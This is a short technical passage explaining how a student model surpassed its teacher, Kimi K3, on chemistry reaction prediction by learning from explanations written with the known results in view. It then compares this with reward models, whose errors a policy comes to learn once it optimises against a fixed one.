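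The chemistry experiment shows that a student can overtake its teacher when the teacher has access to known results. Kimi K3 predicted 57% of the reactions correctly by itself, while the 27B model reached 79% after learning from Kimi's explanations. Kimi wrote those explanations after seeing the recorded product of each training reaction, so the student learned from known results as well as from Kimi's own ability.

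A reward model can play the same role, because its training comparisons contain information about what people prefer. But once the policy reliably produces the responses that a fixed reward model ranks highest, it learns little from further rounds except the reward model's errors, unless the developer collects new comparisons or adds another source of feedback.
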